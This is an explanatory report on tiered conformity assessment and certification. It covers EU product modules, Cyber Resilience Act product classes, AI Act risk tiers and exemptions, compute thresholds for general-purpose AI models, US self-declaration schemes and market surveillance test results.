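# Tiered conformity assessment of digital products and the certification of AI systems before release

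## What conformity assessment is and what its levels measure

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Examples include a toy maker's test report, an audit of a factory's quality system and a laboratory's test attack on a smart card. Many regimes are tiered, so makers of low-risk products check their own work and declare the result, while makers of riskier products must bring in an outside assessor. European lawmakers have used this pattern since the 1990s in laws on products such as machinery, toys and radio equipment. In 2024 the European Union extended it to connected hardware and software through the Cyber Resilience Act, and to artificial intelligence through the AI Act.

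In a conformity assessment, an assessor compares a product with written requirements. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary standard, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", and *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, adopts that definition for AI. The assessor therefore does not consider an expectation that nobody wrote down, however reasonable it may be.

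Conformity assessment starts with a requirement and proceeds through evidence, judgement and a formal statement to later surveillance. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the template for much of EU product law, illustrates each step. Lawmakers write "essential requirements" as results to achieve and leave most technical detail to standards. The manufacturer then compiles a technical file containing a risk analysis, design drawings, calculations and test reports. Someone judges whether this evidence meets the requirements, and regimes differ mainly in who does so. The formal statement is either the manufacturer's declaration or an assessor's certificate, and the manufacturer typically keeps the file available to the authorities for ten years.

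The last stage is market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale. They can order a maker to fix, withdraw or recall a product that breaks the rules. They can also act against a product that meets every requirement but still endangers people. The 2008 decision therefore distinguishes conformity from safety and allows for dangers that a list of requirements may miss.

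### Who assesses, and who vouches for the assessor

Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, distinguish three kinds of assessor in *AI Certification*. The first party is the organisation that supplies the product. The second party has a user's interest in the product, as a bank does when it tests payment terminals before ordering thousands of them. A third party is independent of both. In a self-declaration, which is a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product and is legally responsible for the result. Under ISO/IEC 17000, only a third party can certify, so "self-certification" is strictly a misnomer.

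Certification is a third party's formal statement about a product, an organisation or a person, whereas accreditation is official confirmation that the assessor is competent to make such statements. CEN-CENELEC describe the system in five levels, with level 1 at the top. Level 5 contains the product and the standards it must meet. Levels 4, 3 and 2 contain the rules for assessors, covering respectively the particular scheme they apply, how they carry out an audit or a certification, and the competence they must show. Level 1 contains the rules for the accreditation bodies themselves. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU law relies on a single national accreditation body acting as a non-profit public authority, while the assessors below it are mostly private.

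In EU law, a notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessment under a particular law. Accreditation is the preferred proof that the body is competent, but a member state may do its own evaluation instead if it shows the European Commission and the other member states its evidence.

### Three scales that share one vocabulary

In this field, words such as "level", "class" and "high" can refer to different scales. One scale measures how risky the product is, meaning how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Another measures how strict the requirements are, and a third measures how thoroughly someone checked that the product meets them. The designers of each regime choose how to connect these scales, and their choices differ.

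Aviation requires more thorough assessment of riskier software. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) compares two certification standards, drawing on the documents themselves and interviews with 18 experts. One is DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which has five levels from A (most critical) to E (which includes passenger entertainment software). The worst failure the software could cause determines its level. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how independent the verifiers must be of the people who wrote the code.

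The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements apply to all products with digital elements, but riskier classes are subject to a stricter procedure for checking compliance. These classes include consumer products such as smart door locks, baby monitors and alarm systems. Under the AI Act, the risk class instead determines whether a system needs a conformity assessment at all, since systems below the high-risk threshold can go on sale without one.

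Common Criteria, the other case that Ferreira and colleagues studied, is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL1 to EAL7) grade only the depth of the evaluation, with higher levels requiring more detailed documentation and more demanding methods. An informal description of the design is enough at EAL2, while EAL7 requires a formal specification written in mathematical notation. The vendor lists the security functions the product must have in a document called the Security Target, and the laboratory checks the product against that document. The level does not determine which functions are listed.

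A product can therefore earn a high assurance level even if its vendor claims very little about its security. Suppose a firm sells an encrypted memory stick and makes one claim in its Security Target, that the stick erases its key after ten wrong PINs. A laboratory studies a formal model of the erasing mechanism, tests it, tries to defeat it and finds the claim true. A rival firm makes thirty claims about key storage, firmware updates and resistance to tampering, and its laboratory checks them against a short informal design description. The first stick earns the higher assurance level, but it may still accept new firmware from anyone who plugs it into a laptop. The laboratory did not check for this because the vendor made no claim about firmware updates.

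An assurance level supports a comparison between two products only if their Security Targets contain the same security claims. The usual way to achieve this is a Protection Profile, a shared set of requirements for one category of product. According to Ferreira and colleagues, evaluations in the United States had come to require strict conformance with an approved Protection Profile by 2019.

### The European building blocks

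EU lawmakers choose from a set of standard "modules" in the 2008 decision, ordered from least to most stringent, instead of inventing a new procedure for every product. Jacobs and colleagues count eight modules, lettered A to H, some with variants. The Cyber Resilience Act adopts three routes from this set in its Annex VIII. *Product categories*, from the unofficial handbook CRA Guide, lists them as module A, modules B and C together, and module H.

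Under Module A, internal control, the manufacturer compiles the technical file, keeps production in line with it and declares conformity on its sole responsibility. No outside body takes part.

Modules B and C split the work between design and production. Under module B (type examination), a notified body examines the design and either issues a certificate for the "type" or refuses one and gives its reasons. It may examine a complete specimen, the documents together with specimens of critical parts, or the documents alone. Under module C, the manufacturer then uses its own controls to ensure that each unit matches the approved type.

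Under Module H, full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system from design to final testing and does not certify a specimen of the product. A variant, H1, adds an examination of the design. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies largely follows H1.

Modules A and B require similar paperwork. Both require the manufacturer to produce a risk analysis, drawings, calculations, test reports and a list of the standards it applied. Module B also requires supporting evidence for the design and, where the chosen form of examination calls for them, specimens. The larger difference is that under module B an outside body reviews the file, can run further tests and can refuse approval.

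Once the procedure is complete, the maker affixes the CE marking. By doing so, the maker declares that the product meets all applicable EU requirements and takes full responsibility, even where a notified body took part. Under the 2008 decision, the notified body's number appears beside the mark only where that body has a role in controlling production. A product that went through modules B and C can therefore carry the same mark, without a number, as one that only its maker examined, so a shopper cannot tell from the mark whether an outside body examined the design.

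If a product follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only those. This is called presumption of conformity. A maker may use a different solution, but must then explain in the technical file how it meets the law. Member states or the Commission can object to a standard that does not fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that standards take an average of six years to develop, which the Commission wants to cut to four.

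The framework is under review. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in June that the Commission was treating the rules on standards, market surveillance and the common product framework together, as a "European product act". Lawmakers would have to write a new version of the modules into each product law, so it would not take effect everywhere at once.

### Why buyers need it and why lawmakers use tiers

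Someone buying a connected door lock can compare prices, finishes and battery life, but cannot see the quality of the firmware in the shop and may not learn about it until after a break-in. One of the European Union's two reasons for the Cyber Resilience Act was that users lack the information to choose products with adequate security. The other was that the products themselves are poorly secured, with widespread vulnerabilities and patchy updates.

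A lock maker that spends money on secure code has to charge more, but buyers who cannot tell a secure lock from an insecure one have no reason to pay the difference, so the maker either loses sales or stops investing in security. A believable statement of conformity helps prevent this by letting buyers act on a property they cannot see for themselves. When assessment is mandatory and every lock on sale must carry the CE marking, the marking no longer helps buyers find the best lock, but it keeps the worst ones off the market, provided that the statements behind it are true.

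A maker's declaration and an assessor's certificate are credible for different reasons. Any maker can print a declaration for almost nothing, so buyers have reason to trust it only if a false one is likely to be discovered and to have consequences for the maker. Legal liability and market surveillance are meant to make both likely. A certificate's credibility depends on the assessor's competence and independence, which is why accreditation exists. Kuch and Kirmes point out that accreditation also helps trade by letting countries accept one another's assessments, so exporters do not have to pay for the same examination twice.

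Even if outside assessment is more believable, lawmakers don't require it for every product, partly because of its cost. An examination that adds little to the price of an industrial firewall could make a small firm's bedside lamp too expensive to sell. The 2008 decision directs lawmakers to fit the procedure to the type and degree of risk and to avoid modules that would be too burdensome for the risks involved.

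The supply of assessors is the other constraint. A notified body needs staff who understand the technology, and makers want to hire the same people. If one evaluation occupies two specialists for three months, a body with forty specialists can complete eighty a year. Requiring every connected product to go through such bodies would mostly create a backlog. Tiers direct assessors to the products whose failure would do most harm. The drawback is that assurance in the lowest tier depends entirely on the maker's own declaration and whatever problems the surveillance authorities find.

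### What self-declaration assumes

EU lawmakers have another argument for relying on the maker that does not depend on cost. In 2008 they reasoned that the maker knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore "best placed" to carry out the complete assessment. This is persuasive for a kettle, because a firm that chose the heating element, thermostat and wiring can predict what the kettle will do in nearly any kitchen and can test the few conditions that worry it.

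CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's earlier medical device directives, notified bodies insisted on full quality assurance for devices containing software, even where the law allowed makers to rely on product examination. The notified bodies reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so examining the product gave too little assurance and they had to look at how the maker developed it. The newer regulations do not require full quality assurance for these devices, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen a route without it.

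The gap widens with complex AI models. Kuch and Kirmes argue that assessors can examine "black-box" systems such as deep neural networks only indirectly, through the developer's management system and monitoring in use. In their view, this is because the models' behaviour is only partly predictable and researchers have not yet settled how to measure properties such as robustness. They still think certification can work for such systems, given suitable schemes and test methods.

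Self-declaration assumes that a maker can know and state how its product will behave. The developer of an AI model may well know more about it than any outsider and still not know enough to state what it will do. If nobody can fully specify the model's behaviour, it is unclear whether the vendor's own declaration is enough. Hiring an outside assessor does not by itself solve this problem, because the assessor also needs a stated requirement to check against.

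## How a product or model is assigned to a tier

In a tiered regime, a product's tier determines whether an outsider will examine it at all, so assigning the wrong tier can do more damage than a careless assessment later. Lawmakers use three kinds of rule to assign tiers. The Cyber Resilience Act relies on lists of product functions, the AI Act relies mostly on lists of uses, and rules for the most capable AI models rely on measurements, such as the amount of computation used in training.

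### Lists of product functions

The Cyber Resilience Act sorts products into four classes. Its annexes list 19 product categories as "important, class I", four as "important, class II" and three as "critical". Every other product within the Act's scope falls into the default class.

Under Article 7 of the Act, a category of important products must meet at least one of two criteria. Its products must either mainly protect the security of other products, networks or services, as an intrusion detector does, or perform a function that could disrupt or damage many other products or harm users. For critical products, the Commission must also find that operators of essential services depend critically on the category, or that security failures in it could seriously disrupt critical supply chains.

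| Class | Examples | Can the maker assess the product alone? | Routes involving an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Photo editors, word processors, games | Yes | Optional |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems, routers, smart door locks | Only where it applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme | Modules B and C, or module H |
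| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detectors, hypervisors, tamper-resistant chips | No, except for open-source software | Modules B and C, module H, or an EU cybersecurity certificate at level "substantial" or above |
| Critical | Smart meter gateways, smartcards, payment terminals | No | An EU certificate if the Commission has made one mandatory for the category, otherwise the class II routes |

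Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver standards. "Substantial" is the middle of three assurance levels in EU cybersecurity certification.

*Decoding the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the condition on class I applies to each requirement separately. A maker can assess its own product against the requirements that an applied standard covers, but needs a notified body to assess the rest. If no standard exists, the maker needs a notified body unless one of the other two instruments is available. The route therefore depends partly on when the standards bodies finish their work.

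That timetable is tight. The first supporting standard was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and contains only generic principles. Standards for particular product categories are still to come. The European Union's timeline shows a further batch due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full. There were also no notified bodies to assess products under the Act when the rules for designating them took effect, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies*. If the standard for a category is late, many makers of those products will need a notified body at the same time.

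As an exception, the maker of a free and open-source product in either important class may use module A if it publishes the technical documentation when the product goes on the market. An open-source firewall can therefore reach customers without the outside assessment that a proprietary one needs. In effect, lawmakers accepted public inspection in place of a notified body's assessment, although nobody is required to read the published documentation. The exception does not cover critical products.

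The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act factsheet* (2022) estimated that 90% of products would fall in the default class. The estimate accompanied the original proposal, and lawmakers have since moved some products to stricter classes and others to less strict ones. The factsheet gave smart speakers as an example of a default product, but those with a built-in virtual assistant are now in class I. Operating systems, its example of a product that always needs third-party assessment, are now in class I too. The 90% is best read as a rough guide to what lawmakers intended.

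### Sorting a photo app, a password manager and a smart meter gateway

A product's class depends on its "core functionality". The Act does not define this term, but the Commission defined it in non-binding guidance in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of that guidance, describes it as the main features or technical capabilities that the product needs to fulfil its intended purpose. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* adds that a product has only one core functionality, however many other things it can do. The maker compares this functionality with the category descriptions in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025).

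A photo-editing app that people download to their phones and that backs up pictures to the maker's server is covered by the Act because users install it and it connects to a network. (An editor that runs entirely on a remote server and opens in a browser would usually fall outside the Act.) The app's core functionality is editing pictures, which matches none of the 26 listed categories. The app may also contain a small browser for opening links. Browsers are a class I category, but a listed component does not move the whole product into its class. The Commission makes the same point with a news app that has an embedded browser. The photo app therefore stays in the default class, and its maker can use module A.

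A password manager is in class I. The Commission's description covers products that store passwords on a device or a remote server, including browser extensions and hardware versions. The maker then looks for a harmonised standard. In June 2026, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for password managers* (2026) was still an enquiry draft, a version sent out for comment. If the final version becomes a harmonised standard and the maker applies all of it, the maker can use module A for the requirements the standard covers. A password manager built into a smartphone does not go through this process separately. The phone generally does not count as a password manager either, because storing passwords is not its core functionality.

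A smart meter gateway controls communication between metering equipment and outside parties such as the utility company. Frumento (2026), in a webinar on the gateway standard, stressed that the gateway is different from the meter itself. A gateway in the Commission's sense stores and processes meter data, supports encryption, includes a firewall and can control other devices. Such a device is a critical product. If the Commission has made an EU certificate mandatory for the category, the maker must obtain one; otherwise, it follows the class II routes. An outside body examines the gateway in both cases. A meter that only measures and reports does not fit the description and would be a default product unless it matched another category.

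Function lists work well for products with one obvious function but give odd results for products that combine several. A router with a built-in firewall counts as a router and belongs in class I, while a standalone firewall belongs in class II. The same firewall code may therefore need an outside examination in a standalone firewall but not in a router.

Lists also go out of date. The Commission can add a category or move one between classes, but it should normally give makers at least 12 months to adjust, so a new kind of risky product is likely to be in the default class at first. The current lists include some AI products, such as browsers with AI agents and smart home assistants. A browser with an agent is in class I because it is a browser, regardless of how much the agent can do on the user's behalf.

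### Lists of uses

The AI Act sorts most systems by their purpose. Its Annex III lists specific uses, such as ranking job applicants, in eight areas that include education, employment, law enforcement and border control. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless an exemption applies. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

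The exemption is in Article 6(3). It lets a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, treat a system on the list as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives four conditions, of which the system must meet at least one:

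- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

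Suppose a firm sells software that converts CVs into a uniform layout for recruiters. The firm could reasonably call this a narrow procedural task and claim the exemption. If the firm then adds a feature that scores applicants on their likely performance, the software is profiling people and the exemption no longer applies. A tool that highlights "relevant experience" in each CV falls between these cases. The firm might describe the highlighting as preparatory work, while a rejected applicant might say it determined who got an interview.

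The provider makes this judgement itself and does not need anyone's approval. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and give the document to the authorities if they ask for it.

The July 2026 amendments kept this arrangement but narrowed the route by which AI in regulated products becomes high-risk. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally no longer count, but software that could close the doors on a passenger still would. A product that needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of radio spectrum, also no longer brings its AI into the high-risk class.

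Some products fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If the AI Act would let the provider assess its own system but the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessment, the product still needs the outside assessment for the cybersecurity requirements.

Lists of uses also have gaps. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Covering a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation.

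The larger difficulty is that a system's tier depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works for a CV-scoring tool, which does one thing. But a general-purpose chatbot can score CVs, mark essays and summarise asylum claims, even if its vendor advertised none of these uses. The AI Act deals with this by transferring the provider's duties to whoever uses a system for a new, high-risk purpose. That may be an employer who knows far less about the model than the company that trained it.

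### Measured thresholds

For general-purpose models, lawmakers have looked for a criterion that does not depend on how the vendor describes its product. The most common is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion article by an AI governance consultant, notes that US proposals have used 10²⁶, ten times as many. These proposals include California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress.

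Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the EU threshold. Training on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and put the model above it. Computation on this scale also requires a lot of expensive hardware, so it is hard to hide.

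As the example suggests, a small change in the training plan can change a model's legal status without changing its risk much. De Mooy points out that developers can plan training runs to stay under the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can also obtain the same abilities with fewer operations, which makes the threshold less effective. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning may improve what a finished model can do while adding little to its total compute. That total also doesn't account for safeguards or access. Two models with identical totals pose different risks if one is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the other.

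De Mooy concludes that compute should be used to decide which models to examine, not to define risk. This seems right, and the EU threshold partly works this way. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The alternative is to test what a model can do. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government review of certain models before release. The order relies on a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Such a test measures something closer to what governments worry about, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a developer cannot avoid it by using fewer operations.

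However, the result is available only once there is a model to test, and a developer who does not know the criteria cannot predict it. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published benchmark could reveal attack methods or help developers train a model to score just below the cut-off. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but wants the government to publish the categories of capability that trigger a review. US export controls offer a precedent. For decades they have included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret.

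### Whether vendors choose their own scrutiny

In some schemes the maker chooses how much scrutiny its product gets. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for consumer smart devices in 2020. The scheme is voluntary for most products, with home Wi-Fi routers the main exception. It has four levels, each building on the one before. Level 1 covers basic requirements such as unique default passwords and software updates. Level 2 adds evidence that the maker considered security throughout the design process. For both levels the maker declares that the device conforms and submits supporting evidence. At level 3 an approved laboratory also analyses the device's software for known weaknesses, and at level 4 it also tries to break into the device.

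A camera maker that wants to avoid laboratory testing can apply for level 2. This is legitimate because the level appears on the label, where shoppers can compare it with a rival's. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor that puts its product in too low a class gets the same CE marking as every other vendor, so accurate classification matters much more.

Critics argue that self-classification lets vendors choose their own scrutiny in mandatory regimes too. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, this is true mainly of products with several functions. The guidance treats promotional material as evidence of core functionality, so a maker cannot plausibly advertise a product as a password manager and call it a notepad in its technical file. CMS warns that a maker who wrongly puts an important product in the default class may face high remediation costs and lose access to the market.

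Bundling gives a maker more room to argue for a lower tier. For example, a family organiser app might include a calendar, shared lists and a password vault. If the maker sells the vault separately, the guidance treats it as its own product, which belongs in class I. If the vault comes only as part of the app, the maker can argue that the app's core functionality is organising family life, which would put the whole app in the default class. The vault would still have to meet the same security requirements, but the maker could judge for itself whether it did, without having to apply a standard or involve a notified body.

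The charge is more serious for the AI Act. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption avoids most of the high-risk requirements as well as the assessment. The provider also judges for itself whether its system poses a "significant risk", a test much vaguer than a description of a password manager. The rule on profiling limits this discretion, since a provider cannot avoid it by claiming that the risk is small.

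Measured thresholds leave less to the vendor's interpretation, although the vendor still decides how much compute to use and usually counts it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government decides which models are covered, but participation is voluntary for developers. De Mooy suggests that companies have probably cooperated so far because they expect resistance to leave them worse off.

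## How self-declaration works and when it fails

Most manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act will be able to use module A, which does not require an outsider to read their technical file before the product goes on sale. An outsider may never read it, but the manufacturer still has a lot of work to do.

### Module A, from risk assessment to recall

Suppose a firm makes a phone-controlled bedside lamp. Under the Act's official text on EUR-Lex, the firm starts with a cybersecurity risk assessment that considers what the lamp is for, how people are likely to use it, what network it will join and how long it will be used. The firm then records which of the Act's security requirements apply and how it will meet them. If it decides that one does not apply, it has to justify that in writing. The firm might put more effort into preventing a stranger from reaching the owner's laptop through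 the lamp, which it considers a serious danger, than into preventing a stranger from switching on the light, which it considers a nuisance.

Much of the lamp's software will come from outside the firm. The firm must take care that these components do not weaken the product, even when they are free open-source code. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. It also lists the components in a "software bill of materials", which it does not have to publish.

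The firm then tests the lamp. Module A allows it to do this in its own laboratory, with its own staff and without accreditation. The results go into the technical file with the risk assessment and the design documents. The file also records how the firm chose the support period, the time during which it will fix vulnerabilities. The support period must be at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy.

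The declaration is short. It identifies the lamp and its maker, states that the maker has demonstrated compliance, lists any standards the maker relied on and carries a signature. The maker then puts the CE marking on the lamp. A maker that sells only software can put the marking on a website instead.

The declaration also covers how the firm handles vulnerabilities, which remains its duty after the sale. It must keep each security update available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the lamp, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A notified body periodically audits how the maker handles vulnerabilities under module B, according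 to Springlex's online copy of the relevant annex, *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*. Under module A, nobody checks this unless a market surveillance authority decides to investigate.

If an authority does check, it can require the firm to provide everything needed to demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority understands. This obligation lasts for the usual ten years or until the end of the support period, whichever is later, so the firm may have to demonstrate conformity long after the engineers who designed the lamp have left. If the firm has reason to believe that the lamp does not conform, it must immediately fix, withdraw or recall it, even if no authority has asked it to.

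The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. The rest of the Act takes full effect on 11 December 2027, according to the European Union timeline. Article 64 sets the maximum fine for breaking the security requirements or the maker's main duties at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €5 million or 1%. A firm that misleads an inspector about a flaw therefore risks a smaller fine for the deception than for the flaw, although it could presumably face both.

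### Declarations in the United States

American regulators accept declarations for some products that Europeans insist on approving, and refuse them for others that Europeans leave to the maker.

The United States uses self-declaration for cars. A carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and attaches a label that says so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it buys cars, tests them and can order a recall if a car breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect that no standard covers. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. It helps the American system that there are few carmakers and most have a lot to lose. Police also record serious crashes, and registration records help the maker find owners in a recall.

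The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity for equipment that emits radio noise only as a by-product, such as a computer monitor. The supplier measures the emissions against numerical limits, keeps the records and names a responsible party in the United States. The supplier files nothing with the FCC, which can later ask for the records or a sample. Equipment that transmits on purpose, such as a phone or a Wi-Fi router, generally needs certification by an outside body. Any competent laboratory that tests a monitor can detect emissions above the limits, so testing easily exposes a false declaration.

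The federal attestation form for secure software was a different kind of declaration. It grew out of the response to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached government networks through a routine software update. According to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain a self-attestation before using a producer's software. The producer had to state that it followed certain secure development practices, but it made no claim about how well any particular program would resist attack.

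The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Then, in January 2026, OMB director Vought ended the requirement to use the form. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance to ask for. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden administration official described the change as the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity.

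"Unproven" seems fair, but Vought offered no measurements to show that the form had failed. Agencies had used the common version for less than two years. The form would also have been hard to evaluate, since neither a break-in nor years without one would show whether the producer told the truth about its practices.

### What testers find in the shops

The obvious way to judge self-declaration is to compare the failure rates of self-declared and certified products. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, looked for such a comparison after the European Commission asked it in 2008 to accept suppliers' declarations for low-risk electrical equipment. OSHA requires approval by an independent laboratory, which tests a sample and then typically inspects each factory two to four times a year. *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's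 Declaration of Conformity* (2010), OSHA's reply in the Federal Register, reports that commenters agreed no data from the United States or Europe could distinguish the safety of third-party-approved equipment from that of other equipment.

Injury statistics were the nearest substitute. In 2005, about 0.46 of every 100,000 American private-sector workers missed at least three days of work because of injuries linked to electrical equipment. The EU figure was 0.87, for absences of more than three days. OSHA admitted that the figures came from different kinds of records and did not specifically count injuries from non-conforming products, but it still took them as a reason for caution and turned the request down. The Commission said that the only electrical product to cause a fatal accident in the EU in ten years was a steam iron whose design changed during production, after a third party had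 tested it. OSHA pointed out that the Commission had not explained which records it had searched.

Market surveillance campaigns show how often self-declared goods fail. In 2006, authorities from 15 member states began a joint project on portable lamps. Of the 226 lamps they examined, 162 failed at least one technical requirement and 74 had serious hazards. In a later campaign covering 210 extension-cord sets, only one set in six complied fully, and authorities judged 58% dangerous enough to justify a sales ban or recall.

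Newer campaigns have produced similar results. EMC ADCO's *14th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2021-22* (2023) reports that national authorities judged 47% of 78 types of USB hub compliant. Mediaconnect's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* reports that 91 of 173 products failed, and Spielwarenmesse's *EU testing finds majority of radio controlled toys fail interference standards* reports that 71 of 88 toys did. BAVG, Austria's federal consumer health office, reports that only 15 of 89 activity toys, such as swings and indoor climbing frames, met the safety requirements.

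These rates are probably much higher than the rate for all self-declared products, because authorities with small budgets tend to test the products they already suspect. Many of the failures also concern paperwork. For example, 61 of the 88 radio-controlled toys fell short on warnings, markings or instructions. The Commission raised the sampling problem with OSHA and added that lamps and extension cords are cheap, simple goods. OSHA answered that the declarations had still let large numbers of dangerous products reach the market. Both were right, because the Commission cared about the typical product, while OSHA worried about the worst ones, since it had a legal duty to give workers a high degree of protection.

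For *Product Safety* (2023), the UK's product regulator, OPSS, used a sample closer to what people ordinarily buy. It had laboratories test 700 popular items in categories such as kettles, dolls, phone chargers and table lamps. Of these, 360 complied fully and 81 had faults that could cause harm. The other 259 mostly had labelling and marking problems that were unlikely to affect safety directly. OPSS warns that its sampling method does not support national estimates, and it did not separate the results by assessment route. Even so, a harmful-fault rate of about 12% looks very different from the figures for extension cords.

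The testing industry has run surveys of its own. Members of its trade association, the TIC Council, sell third-party testing and certification, so they gain if lawmakers lose faith in self-declaration. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), a certifier's account of the latest survey, reports that 85 of 120 self-declared electrical products failed safety tests and 28 had dangerous faults. A laboratory with no ties to the association tested the products, but the association's members bought them. Wennersten (2023), who works for the certifier Intertek, describes buying 20 of them in four shops in northern Stockholm.

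Wennersten adds that the share with dangerous faults had risen from 17% in the 2017 survey to 23%. With a random sample of 120, a result of 23% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 31%, so the increase could be due to chance. A more basic weakness is that the 2022 survey included no certified products. It supports the claim that many self-declared appliances break the rules, but it cannot show how many of those faults certification would have prevented.

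Some evidence suggests that third-party examination does not prevent all failures. EU law requires a notified body to examine the design of gas appliances before they go on sale. Yet the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 54 of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers failed, 31 of them on performance. The Commission does not report how many of the failing products had a valid certificate. Some makers may have skipped the examination, and others may have changed the product after passing it.

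*2019 2020 Check Testing Report* (Atkins, 2022) describes a campaign in Australia and New Zealand that tested 96 models in "Level 3", the highest-risk class, where suppliers must get a certificate and register the product. About seven in ten models passed. Of the 22 LED lamps, 11 failed, and seven of those 11 were unregistered. Atkins does not say how many unregistered lamps passed, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that mandatory certification does little about sellers who ignore it.

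Together, the tests show that a CE marking on a cheap electrical product is a poor guide to whether the product meets the rules. They do not show how much more reliable the marking would be if an assessor had checked the product.

### When skimping pays

According to the officials who tested the lamps, module A assumes that makers complete the assessment before they apply the CE marking. To explain the results, they suggested that this assumption did not hold in a fragmented market like the one for lamps.

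Let s be what a vendor saves by skimping on design and testing, p the chance that someone catches it, and L what it loses if that happens, including fines, recall costs and lost sales. Skimping pays when

s > p × L.

If s is €200,000 and L is €5 million, the two sides are equal when p is 200,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 4%. A vendor that thinks its chance of getting caught is below 4% expects to gain by skimping.

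The same calculation provides the best argument for self-declaration. Suppose that 1,000 vendors each sell one such product, and that an authority picks 50 of them at random and tests them perfectly. Any vendor that breaks the rules then has a 5% chance of getting caught, so all 1,000 have a reason to comply. Certification would take 1,000 examinations to reach them all. At €30,000 each, that costs €30 million instead of €1.5 million. Self-declaration also means that nobody has to wait for an assessor, which matters for a seasonal product or a small firm running out of cash. Under module B, a modification that may affect conformity needs additional approval, whereas a maker using module A can reassess the product itself and release the new version the same day.

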